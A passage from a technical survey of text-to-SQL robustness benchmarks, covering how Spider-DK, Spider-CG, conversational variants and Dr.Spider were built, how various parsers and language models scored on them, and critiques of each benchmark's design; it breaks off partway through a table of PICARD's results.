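The five graduate students who failed on GeoQuery's question about "major cities" had no way to know what counts as major. GeoQuery began with its own query language. The University of Texas at Austin's guide to that language, *Geoquery*, lists `major` as a basic term but explains only that it applies to things such as major cities and major rivers, without giving a threshold. Similarly, Suhr and colleagues report that a "good restaurant" in the Restaurants dataset is always one with a rating above 2.5, even when the question does not mention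 ratings.

Gan and colleagues consider it more worrying when a parser fails on knowledge similar to that in its training data, and they designed Spider-DK to test that case.

Spider's annotators tried to avoid questions that need outside knowledge, but Gan and colleagues still found five kinds of it in the training questions. Some of it is hard to avoid. For example, the natural question about a column called `max_speed` contains the word "max", which in most other questions indicates that the query needs SQL's `MAX` function.

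### Choosing and editing the questions

Gan and colleagues took 535 items from Spider's development set, edited 265 and left 270 unchanged. Spider-DK is about half the size of the development set because many questions offer no natural place for this kind of knowledge. They also limited the number of unedited questions, since too many would make the effect of the knowledge harder to see.

Some edits change only the question. A request for a list "in the order of birth date" became one for the "order of their birth date from old to young". The gold query stays the same, because SQL sorts from the earliest date to the latest by default, and that puts the oldest person first. Other edits change the query as well. "Compute the average age of dogs" has this gold query:

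`SELECT avg(age) FROM dogs`

The edited question asks for the average age of abandoned dogs, and its gold query has a new condition:

`SELECT avg(age) FROM dogs WHERE abandoned_y = 1`

Spider-DK mixes meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits. Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) write in the online data repository, *Spider-DK*, that they slightly modified three of the databases to accommodate the rarely seen knowledge.

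Gan and colleagues tried to keep the new questions unambiguous and mostly reused knowledge that resembles the training set's. Their paper does not describe any independent review like the two rounds that Spider-Syn had. They report that the mix of query difficulty is close to Spider's, with 20.6% easy, 41.8% medium, 14.8% hard and 19.1% extra hard. (Those shares add up to only 96.3%, so at least one of them must be a misprint.)

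### The five kinds of knowledge

The examples in this table come from Spider's training questions. The last column gives each kind's share of the 265 edited items.

| Kind of knowledge | Training example | SQL it requires | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted columns | "Find the name of the teacher who…" | `SELECT firstname, lastname` | 28.7% |
| Simple inference | "…date of birth from old to young" | `ORDER BY date_of_birth ASC` | 24.5% |
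| Synonym of a stored value | "List the state in the US" | `WHERE billing_country = "USA"` | 27.5% |
| Word that implies a yes/no condition | "How many students got accepted after the tryout?" | `WHERE decision = "yes"` | 8.3% |
| Column name that looks like a SQL function | "…with max speed higher than 1000" | `WHERE max_speed > 1000` | 12.5% |

The shares correspond to 76, 65, 73, 22 and 33 items. These add up to 269, four more than the number of edited items, because a few items need two kinds of knowledge.

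Omitted columns mostly involve names. If a table stores first and last names separately, a user who asks for a person's "name" wants both. For a question about the names of some professionals, RAT-SQL with the language model GAP, the best parser in the study, returned only `first_name`. Suhr and colleagues had pointed out that databases differ in how they store names. A parser trained on databases with a single name column has to adapt to a database with two.

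The phrase "from old to young" requires a simple inference because it means descending order for an age column but ascending order for a date-of-birth column. Spider's training questions contain both cases. RAT-SQL with GAP sorted birth dates in descending order, which lists the youngest first.

Many synonyms of stored values are adjectives, such as "French" for a singer whose country is France. Given the request "List all American airline names and their abbreviations", the same parser listed every airline and left out the condition on the country. Wang and colleagues show in their work on PROTON that another parser, LGESQL, failed on a question about singers "who are not French". It searched for singers whose name was not "French" instead of using the `Citizenship` column.

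Words that imply a yes/no condition most resemble GeoQuery's "major", since both add a condition that the question does not spell out. Gan and colleagues limited this kind to columns with two possible values, so a parser never has to guess a number. It still has to recognise such columns, and the words vary by domain, such as "accepted" for students and "abandoned" for dogs. When asked "What is the average age of all the abandoned dogs?", RAT-SQL with GAP averaged the age of all the dogs.

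When a column name looks like a function, a parser can read the same word as both. Given "max speed", it may pick the column `max_speed` and also apply the function, producing `max(max_speed)`. One stadium table has a column called `average`, which holds average attendance. For "Show average attendance for all stadiums", RAT-SQL with GAP wrote `avg(average)`, which takes the average of the averages.

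### The scores, and what the average hides

Gan and colleagues tested five parsers trained only on Spider's original training set. They ran each parser on Spider-DK, on the 535 original questions it was built from, and on 125 training questions that contain the same kinds of knowledge. Scores are exact-match percentages.

| Parser | 125 training questions | 535 originals | Spider-DK | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
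| GNN | 61.6 | 46.2 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| IRNet | 87.2 | 53.8 | 33.1 | 20.7 |
| RAT-SQL | 93.6 | 61.1 | 35.8 | 25.3 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 92.0 | 73.3 | 40.9 | 32.4 |
| RAT-SQL with GAP | 98.4 | 67.8 | 44.1 | 23.7 |

Much of the gap between 98.4% and 44.1% has nothing to do with rare knowledge. RAT-SQL with GAP had trained on those 125 questions and their gold queries, so it may have memorised them. Its high score there shows that it can write the queries such questions need, but not that it learned to reverse the sort order for "old to young" when the column changes from age to date of birth. Accuracy had already dropped to 67.8% on the original development questions, whose databases were new to the parser. The edits caused the further fall to 44.1%.

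That gap of 23.7 points is itself too small a figure, because half of Spider-DK consists of unedited questions. On the 265 edited questions alone, RAT-SQL with GAP scored 27.1%. Its accuracy on the unedited ones follows from the two published scores:

(0.441 × 535 − 0.271 × 265) / 270 ≈ (236 − 72) / 270 ≈ 61%.

The calculation can go one step further. The parser should give the same answers to the 270 unedited questions in both runs, unless the small changes to three databases affected some of them. It got about 363 of the 535 originals right. If 164 of those were the unedited questions, the other 199 were originals of the edited ones, which is 75% of 265. The edits therefore cut its accuracy from about 75% to 27%, and the gap on the questions that actually changed is about 48 points, twice the published one. The same calculation for all five parsers gives these rounded figures, again in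 percent:

| Parser | Unedited questions | Edited questions, before editing | Edited questions, after editing | Gap on edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 45 | 48 | 7 | 41 |
| IRNet | 47 | 61 | 19 | 42 |
| RAT-SQL | 55 | 68 | 17 | 51 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 62 | 85 | 20 | 65 |
| RAT-SQL with GAP | 61 | 75 | 27 | 48 |

The 85% for RAT-SQL with BERT is surprisingly high. On the 535 originals, this parser beat the version with GAP by 5.5 points, although GAP has the higher published score on the whole development set (71.8% to 69.7%). GAP did better on Spider-DK, which Gan and colleagues take as a sign that its extra training gave it a better grasp of domain knowledge. If BERT did unusually well on this sample of originals, comparing how far each parser's score fell exaggerates GAP's advantage. GAP's lead of about 20 correct answers on the edited questions is better evidence.

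### Results by kind of knowledge

Scores on the edited questions vary widely with the kind of knowledge they need. The item counts in brackets are calculated from the published shares.

| Parser | Omitted columns (76) | Simple inference (65) | Value synonyms (73) | Yes/no conditions (22) | Function-like names (33) | All edited (265) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 5.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 21.2 | 6.8 |
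| IRNet | 9.2 | 4.6 | 42.4 | 4.5 | 27.2 | 19.2 |
| RAT-SQL | 2.6 | 13.8 | 26.0 | 9.1 | 36.4 | 16.6 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 3.9 | 12.3 | 41.1 | 4.5 | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| RAT-SQL with GAP | 7.9 | 20.0 | 53.4 | 9.1 | 42.4 | 27.1 |

IRNet, an older parser without BERT, did almost as well overall as RAT-SQL with BERT because of the value synonyms, which supplied 31 of its 51 correct answers. IRNet uses ConceptNet, a public network of everyday knowledge that records how words and things are related. According to *Towards Complex Text-to-SQL in Cross-Domain Database with Intermediate Representation* (Guo, Zhan and colleagues, 2019), the parser looks up a value from the question in ConceptNet, takes the results filed under "is a type of" and "related terms", and searches the schema for a column whose name matches one of them. For "France", ConceptNet might return "country", and the parser would then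 mark `country` as the column likely to contain that value.

The paper describes this lookup only for values in single quotation marks. A phrase like "American airline" has none, so the version that Gan and colleagues ran presumably looked up other words too. ConceptNet did not help with the inference about birth dates, where IRNet got only 3 of 65 questions right, and Gan and colleagues say it is not a general solution.

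The lookup finds the right column but not the value stored in it. That is enough under Spider's exact match, which would accept the condition `country = 'American'` even if the table stores "USA". The scores on value synonyms therefore measure how often a parser identified a word as a value and found its column, but not whether it used the database's spelling of that value. In the singers example, the query that Wang and colleagues count as correct compares `Citizenship` with "French". If the column holds country names, that condition excludes no singers, not even French ones. Execution accuracy would probably give lower scores for this kind of knowledge.

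Omitted columns were the most common kind and the hardest for most of the parsers, none of which reached 10%. These failures are real, because a parser that returns only first names has not given the user what they wanted. However, convention partly determines how many columns a vague request calls for, and Spider's training data do not follow one convention consistently. *SQLoom* (2026), which presents a training method for text-to-SQL models, includes a manual review of suspicious training labels. The reviewers confirmed 71 vague questions whose gold queries return extra columns and 37 whose gold queries leave columns out. A parser trained on those labels saw inconsistent examples of which columns to return.

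### Three explanations for the failures

Gan and colleagues offer three reasons for the low scores. One is that some knowledge is too rare in the training data or appears there in unbalanced proportions. For example, the phrase "from old to young" occurs more often with age than with date of birth, so a parser learns to associate it with descending order whatever the column. The original question about birth dates gives no direction, and a parser gets it right by keeping SQL's default ascending order. The edited question adds the phrase, which matches the default, but the parser reverses the order, evidently because the rule it learned was too simple.

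Another reason is that parsers generalise poorly from the examples they are trained on. Many training questions contain value synonyms or imply yes/no conditions, but they cannot cover every case. For instance, a parser may never have seen "United States" stand for "USA", but users would still expect it to handle the synonym. Language models trained on a lot of ordinary text should help, and they did on value synonyms, where RAT-SQL's accuracy rose from 26.0% to 41.1% with BERT and to 53.4% with GAP. They did not help on yes/no conditions, where RAT-SQL got two questions right on its own, one with BERT and two with GAP.

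The yes/no examples also differ in what a model needs to solve them. String matching finds no link between "accepted" and `decision`, although PROTON does. "Abandoned" appears in the column name `abandoned_y`, but RAT-SQL with GAP still left out the condition in the question about dogs. This was probably because it had not learned that an adjective naming a two-valued column restricts the rows, a rule that applies in every domain, rather than because it lacked a fact about animal shelters.

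The third reason is a flaw in how the parsers built queries. Most parsers of the time chose the structure of the query in one step and the tables and columns in another, and nothing prevented them from using the same word in both. A parser could use "max" to choose the function in one step and `max_speed` in the other.

All three explanations fit the printed examples, but Gan and colleagues did not test them by experiment. To test the first, they could have added training questions that pair "old to young" with birth dates and checked whether the reversed orders disappeared. They also give no specific explanation for the omitted columns, which were the most common kind of error.

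### What else changes along with the knowledge

An edit that adds knowledge can also make the query longer. The question about abandoned dogs needs a `WHERE` clause that the original did not, so a parser may fail on it because of the extra clause rather than the missing knowledge. A third version could separate the two causes by asking for the average age of dogs "that weigh more than 10 pounds", which adds a condition of similar complexity but needs no rare knowledge. Only the difference in accuracy between the two longer versions would measure the effect of the missing knowledge. Spider-DK has no such controls. Its overall mix of difficulty resembles Spider's, but that comparison includes the unedited half of Spider-DK and does not pair each question with its original.

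This objection does not apply to edits that leave the query unchanged, such as the one about the order of birth dates. If most of the inference questions are like that example, their scores of 4.6% to 20.0% are the clearest evidence in the set that something other than difficulty lowers accuracy.

Some of the subsets are very small. With 22 yes/no questions, one answer moves the score by 4.5 points, and two correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 29% (a 95% confidence interval). On value synonyms, IRNet and RAT-SQL with BERT differ by one question. The questions are also not independent. "Compute the average age of abandoned dogs" and "What is the average age of all the abandoned dogs?" are both in the set and have the same gold query. The total score is much more reliable, since 27.1% on 265 questions has a margin of only about 5 points either way.

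The label "domain knowledge" is also imprecise. It is common sense in any domain that the oldest person has the earliest birth date. Matching "American" to a stored "USA" is a problem of linking words to values, and `avg(average)` is a fault in how the parser assembles a query. In *DocuT5*, Soare, Mackie and Dalton (2022) draw the boundary differently. They examined 214 queries that a large version of the language model T5 got wrong on Spider's development set. They attributed 49.2% of the errors to a lack of domain knowledge, but they included wrong tables and misused functions such as `SUM` and `MAX` in that category. They classed the confusion between age and date of birth under "logical errors", which made up only 2.8% of the total, or about six queries.

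Simple inference makes up about a quarter of Spider-DK's edited questions, but a much smaller share of the mistakes that Soare and colleagues found on Spider. The overall Spider-DK score depends on the mix its makers chose, and a different mix of the same five kinds of question would have produced a larger or smaller gap. The scores for each kind are therefore more useful than the overall score, despite the small samples.

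### Later parsers on Spider-DK

The word links that Wang and colleagues extracted from language models raised exact match on Spider-DK from 38.5% to 46.4% for RAT-SQL with GraPPa, and from 48.4% to 51.0% for LGESQL with ELECTRA. The same links added only 1.9 and 1.0 points on Spider. The larger benefit on Spider-DK suggests that the language models already had some of the knowledge and that the parsers had not been using it. Wang and colleagues did not score the edited and unedited questions separately, so it is unclear how many of the extra correct answers needed such knowledge.

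LGESQL needed the new links to correctly answer a question asking for "the average and maximum id for each type of pet". Without them, its query attempted to average the pets' types. The average of identification numbers has no practical use, so a question like this mainly tests whether a parser follows the wording.

Soare and colleagues gave the parser the knowledge in writing, reasoning that a human analyst who did not understand a table would consult its documentation. They wrote short descriptions of tables and ambiguous columns, including what 0 and 1 mean in yes/no columns, and added them to the model's input. Scores rose by 2.4 points on Spider-DK and 2.3 on Spider, so the descriptions helped about as much on both sets, even though Spider-DK's questions were supposed to depend more on such knowledge.

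The most recent results are far better. The SQLoom method trains a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) to prefer correct queries over nearly correct ones, such as a query with `>` where the question requires `>=`. The model reaches 88.7% execution accuracy on Spider's development set and loses at most 0.6 points on Spider-DK, so it gets at most about 64 of the 535 Spider-DK questions wrong. Even if all those errors were on edited questions, it would still answer 76% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 27% for the best parser in 2021. Execution accuracy also tests stored values more strictly.

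Part of this success may come from knowledge that the method adds to the schema as written descriptions of tables, value types and likely pitfalls. Systems that send each question through several calls to a large general model such as GPT-4 do worse in the same comparison, falling 8.8 to 12.1 points below their Spider scores. GPT-4 is unlikely to lack the knowledge that older people have earlier birth dates, so some of its losses may instead come from Spider's own conventions, such as returning two columns for a "name", which a model can learn by training on Spider. But such training does not always help. *OmniSQL* (2025) reports two models that did worse on Spider-DK after fine-tuning for text-to-SQL.

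## Familiar parts in new combinations: Spider-CG

Spider-CG, a benchmark from 2022, tests whether a parser that can handle two parts of a question separately can also handle them together. It therefore measures compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of elements that all occurred in training. *Improving Generalization in Language Model-Based Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Rai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A parser that has learned from one question asking "how many heads are in the department" and another asking "how many people are older than 56" should be able to count the department heads who are older than 56.

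Spider-Syn and Spider-DK add unfamiliar words or knowledge to the questions. Spider-CG takes its phrases from existing Spider questions, so only the combinations are new.

### Cutting the questions into parts

*Measuring and Improving Compositional Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Component Alignment* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) recombines parts of Spider's questions to make new ones. This requires knowing which words in a question correspond to which part of its query. A program first cut the training and development questions into sub-sentences, using a grammatical parser to find where phrases and subordinate clauses begin. In a sample of 500 development questions, fewer than 3% of the cuts were unsatisfactory. Two graduate students then matched each sub-sentence with its part of the query. They labelled every question twice and discussed any disagreements. The resulting dataset is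 called Spider-SS.

The labels are in NatSQL, a simplified form of SQL that a program can convert to the real thing. One question about racetracks shows why:

| Sub-sentence | NatSQL |
|---|---|
| What are the locations | `SELECT Track.Location` |
| that have both tracks with more than 90000 seats, | `WHERE Track.Seating > 90000` |
| and tracks with fewer than 70000 seats? | `AND Track.Seating < 70000` |

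These conditions would contradict each other in a single `WHERE` clause, since no track can have both more than 90,000 seats and fewer than 70,000. The correct SQL needs two complete queries combined with `INTERSECT`, and its two `SELECT` clauses do not match the three parts of the question.

### Substituting and appending

Spider has a question asking for the nation of the singer "who have a song having 'Hey' in its name", and another that lists singers "ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest". Substitution replaces the first phrase with the second. The new question is "What is the nation of the singer ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest", and its query is:

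`SELECT country FROM singer ORDER BY age DESC`

Appending keeps the phrase about "Hey" and joins the sorting phrase to it with "and". The query now needs both parts:

`SELECT country FROM singer WHERE song_name LIKE '%Hey%' ORDER BY age DESC`

The program moves only conditions and sorting phrases, and only between questions about the same database. Both phrases must also describe the same noun, so the program does not attach "in year 2014 or 2015", from a question about concerts, to the list of singers. Other rules exclude repeated conditions and keep the queries no more complex than Spider's own, with at most three `WHERE` conditions and one `ORDER BY` clause.

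This produced 45,599 questions. In the table, "known" databases are those in Spider's training set and "new" ones are those in its development set.

| Set | Questions | Easy | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider development set | 1,034 | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Substituted, known databases | 20,686 | 28.6% | 12.3% |
| Substituted, new databases | 2,883 | 37.6% | 12.0% |
| Appended, known databases | 18,793 | 3.3% | 39.3% |
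| Appended, new databases | 3,237 | 2.4% | 30.4% |

Gan and colleagues call the substituted questions in-distribution because their mix of difficulty is roughly the same as Spider's, and the appended ones out-of-distribution because they are harder. Substituted questions can also combine phrases that never occurred together in training, so the labels do not separate old combinations from new ones.

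### The scores

Every parser was trained only on Spider's 7,000 training questions. Parsers marked "NatSQL" learned to write NatSQL instead of SQL, and those marked "segmented" also trained on the same questions cut into parts. Scores are exact-match percentages.

| Parser | Spider | Substituted, known | Substituted, new | Appended, known | Appended, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with GAP | 72.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
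| … NatSQL | 73.9 | 90.2 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 60.5 |
| … segmented | 74.5 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 72.0 | 79.5 | 72.0 | 45.1 | 47.2 |
| … NatSQL | 72.1 | 83.2 | 69.4 | 54.6 | 53.1 |
| … segmented | 71.9 | 91.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| RAT-SQL, NatSQL | 63.2 | 79.1 | 60.7 | 40.6 | 34.5 |
| … segmented | 64.7 | 88.8 | 63.3 | 72.1 | 44.1 |
| GNN, NatSQL | 54.4 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 30.4 | 25.1 |
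| … segmented | 49.3 | 71.9 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 34.6 |

Substitution did little harm, and on new databases the parsers scored within about four points of their Spider scores. Appending lowered accuracy much more. RAT-SQL with GAP fell to 45.2% even on known databases, where every phrase had appeared in its training data.

Part of that fall comes from the scoring. Spider-CG's gold queries are built from the NatSQL labels, whose annotators corrected some of Spider's errors and preferred equivalent queries closer to the question's wording. About 9% of the training labels convert to SQL that does not match Spider's own gold query. A parser trained on Spider's SQL can therefore be marked wrong for a query that matches its training data, so the NatSQL versions are a fairer baseline.

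### Training on the parts

The proposed remedy is to train the parser on one sub-sentence at a time. The parser writes only the clause for that sub-sentence, but it still reads the whole question, because it cannot interpret "how much does it weigh" without knowing what "it" refers to. A program then joins the clauses into a complete query.

Adding segmented training to NatSQL raised accuracy by 7.8 to 9.6 points on appended questions about new databases, and by 14.7 to 31.5 points on those about known ones. RAT-SQL with GAP originally scored 28.5 points lower on appended questions about new databases than on Spider. This difference shrank to 13.4 points with NatSQL, and to 6.2 with segmented training as well. In execution accuracy, which Gan and colleagues report only for the best parsers that write NatSQL, the difference was 6.9 points before segmented training and 1.6 after.

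Spider-CG suits segmented training unusually well, because the program that splits the test questions also made the parts they were assembled from. It usually splits them within a word or two of the original joins. A long question from a real user may not split as cleanly. On Spider's ordinary questions, segmented training changed RAT-SQL's scores by at most 1.5 points and lowered GNN's by 5.1.

Rai and colleagues tried a simpler version with T5-base, a small language model. They put matching markers around each part of the question and the corresponding part of the query. They also added spaces to names such as `pet_age`, which the model would otherwise have broken into meaningless fragments. Execution accuracy on appended questions about new databases rose from 54.9% to 63.4% with the markers, 65.9% with the spaces and 69.4% with both. The spaces have nothing to do with combining clauses,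 so some of the original errors must have had a simpler cause than difficulty combining them.

### Are longer questions simply harder?

Appending a phrase makes a question longer as well as new. Published figures allow a rough check on how much the harder mix of queries matters. Wang and colleagues reported RAT-SQL's accuracy on Spider at each level of difficulty: 80.4% on easy queries, 63.9% on medium, 55.7% on hard and 40.6% on extra hard. Weighting these by the mix in the appended questions on new databases gives the score to expect if difficulty were all that mattered:

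0.024 × 80.4 + 0.443 × 63.9 + 0.229 × 55.7 + 0.304 × 40.6 ≈ 55%.

RAT-SQL with NatSQL actually scored 34.5%, so the mix explains only about 7 of the 29 points it lost. The same calculation predicts 66% for the substituted questions, but the model scored 60.7%. Recombining phrases at normal length therefore seems to lower accuracy, but much less than appending them does.

Length could still be a factor, because appended questions may be longer than Spider's own questions at the same level. Other experiments suggest that length matters a lot. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, split Spider's questions in several ways while keeping the same databases in training and testing. T5-base scored 82.0% on a random split, 60.9% when combinations of SQL elements differed as much as possible between training and test, and 49.0% when the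 test set held the longest questions. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022) reports a similar pattern, with 66.2% on new combinations and 50.0% on the longest questions.

Shaw and colleagues noticed that T5 rarely generated queries much longer than the longest in its training data. That failure should matter less on Spider-CG, whose rules keep its queries within Spider's limits. Some of the appended queries have structures that do not occur in Spider, such as an ordinary condition joined by "or" to a condition on a count. Like Spider-DK, Spider-CG has no control questions to separate the effect of length from the effect of the new combinations.

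### Do the questions read naturally?

One computer science graduate checked 2,000 of the generated questions and found about 99% acceptable, meaning they contained the necessary information and made sense. The standard was lenient enough to pass "Show the name of employees named Mark Young?", which contains its own answer. About 5% of the acceptable questions had NatSQL that could not be converted to correct SQL, so a perfect parser would still lose points.

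Gan and colleagues argue that the questions must be close to natural language, since parsers score about the same on the substituted set as on Spider. But the substituted set on new databases has more easy queries, which could offset some of the accuracy lost to awkward wording. The argument is weaker still for appended questions, which probably include most of the odd sentences, such as a request for the nation of a singer who has a certain song "and ordered by age".

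People may not ask such questions often. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) found that the most common 13% of query templates covered 90% of the queries it studied, and that common templates tended to be simple.

### Conversations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the Compositional Generalization in Context Dependent Text-to-SQL Parsing* that users rarely put a complicated request into one sentence. They usually start with something simple and add conditions in later questions. The researchers therefore built SParC-CG and CoSQL-CG from the conversation datasets SParC and CoSQL.

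They compared successive queries in the training conversations to extract the changes between them, such as an added condition. They then applied these changes to other queries and kept only the combinations that did not occur in training. A language model drafted the follow-up questions, and human experts removed unrealistic ones and revised the rest. This left 372 new questions in SParC-CG and either 167 or 267 in CoSQL-CG (the paper gives both figures).

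Exact match was on average 39.3 points lower on the new SParC combinations than on the original development set, and 33.6 points lower for CoSQL. On SParC, the best model fell from 66.9% to 25.8%. It did worse at every level of difficulty, so a harder mix of queries cannot fully explain the drop. The comparison is still imprecise, because a model drafted the new questions and they are not paired with individual originals. At least one gold query is also wrong. It is meant to find US territories with either of two independence years, but it lacks the necessary brackets and would return any country that became independent in the second year.

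Training models to also write the query for each earlier turn helped the weakest models most. The average gain was 3.2 points on SParC-CG and 2.3 on CoSQL-CG, but LGESQL, the strongest model trained this way, gained less than one point on either.

### Large language models

Few researchers have run large language models on Spider-CG, and cost may be one reason. *Adapt and Decompose* (2023) used Spider-SS to write prompts for such models but tested them on a smaller benchmark, partly to limit the expense.

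In *A comprehensive evaluation of ChatGPT's zero-shot Text-to-SQL capability*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT without giving it examples and compared it with three models fine-tuned on Spider.

| Model | Spider, EX | Substituted, EX | Appended, EX | Spider, TS | Appended, TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.1 | 76.6 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 47.9 |
| T5-3B with PICARD | 79.3 | 82.1 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
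| RASAT with PICARD | 80.5 | 82.6 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| RESDSQL-3B with NatSQL | 84.1 | 83.3 | 69.4 | 73.5 | 62.4 |

They conclude that new combinations affect ChatGPT less because it did not train on the combinations in Spider. Execution accuracy supports this, since ChatGPT lost 8.8 points from Spider to the appended questions and the other models lost 11.3 to 14.7. But on test-suite accuracy, which is stricter, ChatGPT lost more than the others, 12.2 points compared with 8.9 to 11.1.

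Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, also found longer queries much harder than queries with new structures. They tested a GPT-4 system on a cleaned version of Spider, with related training questions as examples in the prompt. Its execution accuracy was 86.0% on test queries with new structures and 66.4% on test queries longer than those in training. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model scored 69.7% and 36.1%.

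In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) gave models a library of 1,501 solved questions from BIRD. They wrote groups of test questions whose queries differed from the library's by set amounts. To control for difficulty, they selected questions so that accuracy without the library was about the same in each group. The table shows how many points the models gained from seeing three similar examples from the library.

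| New logic in the query | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Claude-Sonnet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reworded question) | +22.2 | +20.9 |
| About a quarter | +12.0 | +13.5 |
| About half | +10.5 | +7.5 |
| About three quarters | +3.0 | −1.0 |

The same two models wrote the test questions, and the last group contains only 100. The new logic in that group took away most of the benefit of the examples, but both models still answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly with no examples.

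## Changing the question, the database or the query one at a time: Dr.Spider and later schema tests

Spider-Syn, Spider-DK and Spider-CG select different questions and change them in different ways, so comparing their gaps can't establish which kind of change harms a parser most. Dr.Spider, a benchmark from 2023, makes that comparison easier. Its 17 test sets each cover one kind of change, and together they contain about 15,000 pairs of original and altered items. Three sets change the database, nine change the wording of the question, and five change the query along with the few words of the question that correspond to the change.

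### The seventeen test sets

*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds every set from Spider's development questions. The table gives an example of each kind of change. "Operation" refers to the words that call for a SQL operation, such as counting or sorting.

| Test set | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | |
| Column synonym | `country` → `nation` | 2,619 |
| Column abbreviation | `ranking_points` → `rank_pts` | 2,853 |
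| Equivalent content | `age` → `birthyear` | 382 |
| **Question** | | |
| Operation, synonym | "the highest number of flights" → "the most flights" | 953 |
| Operation, implied by phrasing | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" | 399 |
| Column, synonym | "whose hometown is not" → "who were not born in" | 563 |
| Column, implied by phrasing | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 579 |
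| Column, implied by an attribute | "the greatest number of year" → "the longest" | 119 |
| Column, implied by a value | "own cats as pets" → "own cats" | 304 |
| Value, synonym | "USA" → "US" | 506 |
| Several of these at once | "students who are older than 20" → "students over 20" | 1,351 |
| Ordinary paraphrase (control) | "What is the average…" → "Show me your data on the average…" | 2,819 |
| **Query** | | |
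| Comparison | "more than one" → "at least one" | 178 |
| Sort order | "oldest to the youngest" → "youngest to the oldest" | 192 |
| Number not stored in the database | "3 youngest winners" → "8 youngest winners" | 131 |
| Stored text | "from France" → "from Netherlands" | 911 |
| Stored number | "more than 150" → "more than 145" | 410 |

For the synonym and abbreviation sets, a program renamed randomly chosen columns and updated the gold queries to match, repeating this up to five times. The researchers kept only queries that mention a renamed column, because Ma and Wang had found in 2021 that changes elsewhere in a schema lowered models' scores by only 2.5 points on average.

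The equivalent-content set changes how the database stores its data. A column of full names is split into two columns, or a `degree` column with three possible values becomes three yes/no columns. Year of birth is a slightly less exact substitute for age, since two people born in the same year can differ in age by one, but someone asking for the youngest singer wouldn't care which column the database has.

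The five query sets change the question as little as possible. The researchers used only phrases that are common in Spider's training questions, so they wrote "at least" for `>=` and avoided "no less than". They changed numbers by at most 10 and kept the format, so "three" could become "four" but not "4". If a model fails on one of these questions, unfamiliar wording is unlikely to be the reason.

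### Writing the paraphrases

Rewording a question without changing its meaning is harder to automate than renaming a column. Chang and colleagues first hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write five paraphrases of each of 100 Spider questions. Unlike Spider's annotators, these workers saw only a short description of each database, which made them less likely to copy the column names. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

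The researchers sorted those 270 by what had changed, which gave them the nine question categories in the table. To get more paraphrases, they used OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, five examples from one category and a new question, and the model generated 20 paraphrases with an explanation of each.

Next, a smaller language model, trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning. A set of rules then removed those that did not fit their category. Finally, three annotators who knew SQL compared the remaining paraphrases with the gold queries. For instance, they rejected "Which songs have titles and singers?" as a paraphrase of a request for song titles and singer names.

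The annotators accepted 63% of the OPT paraphrases that passed the filters, while only 54% of the crowd paraphrases had kept the original meaning. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works well. The comparison doesn't show that OPT is better than people at paraphrasing, because the filters had already removed many of OPT's failures.

Some paraphrases probably still contain errors. Most had only one reviewer, and on the 5% that all three reviewed, agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Fleiss' kappa). One printed example of a good crowd paraphrase changes "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" into a request for the number of such airlines. If the test included a pair like that, a model that correctly counted the airlines would be marked wrong. Awkward English is less of a concern, since crowdworkers rated the new questions 2.7 out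 of 3 for fluency, the same as Spider's originals.

The categories describe what a paraphrase changes and not how far it strays from the original, which is how *SPENCE* (2026) ranks its paraphrases.

### Relative robustness accuracy

Besides accuracy before and after each change, Chang and colleagues report relative robustness accuracy, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. With s and s′ again standing for a model's scores (1 or 0) on an original item and its altered version,

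relative robustness accuracy = 100 × Σ (s × s′) / Σ s.

Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 original questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it still gets 6 of those 8 right, and it gets 1 of the 2 it had missed. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and its relative robustness accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. The 10-point gap in accuracy understates how many answers changed, because the new correct answer offsets one of the two lost ones.

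This happened with PICARD, the strongest model in the study. PICARD combines T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, with a program that blocks invalid SQL as the model writes it. On the 178 comparison pairs, it scored 68.0% both before and after the change. Its relative robustness accuracy was 89.3%, so it lost about 13 correct answers and gained as many new ones.

The measure also has a weakness, because it excludes questions that a model got wrong before they were altered. On questions where an attribute implied the column, plain T5-3B kept 89.1% of its correct answers and PICARD kept 82.9%, but PICARD still answered more of the altered questions correctly (56.3% versus 52.1%).

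### What PICARD got wrong

The table gives PICARD's execution accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. The last row is an unweighted average over the 17 sets, so the smallest set, with 119 pairs, counts as much as the largest, with 2,853.

| Test set | Before | After | Gap | Relative robustness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column synonym (database) | 73.0 | 56.5 | 16.5 | 74.6 |
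| Column abbreviation (database) | 74.9 | 64.7 | 10.2 | 83.0 |
| Equivalent content (database) | 88.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 49.3 |
| Operation, synonym | 72.6 | 66.3 | 6.3 | 88.0 |
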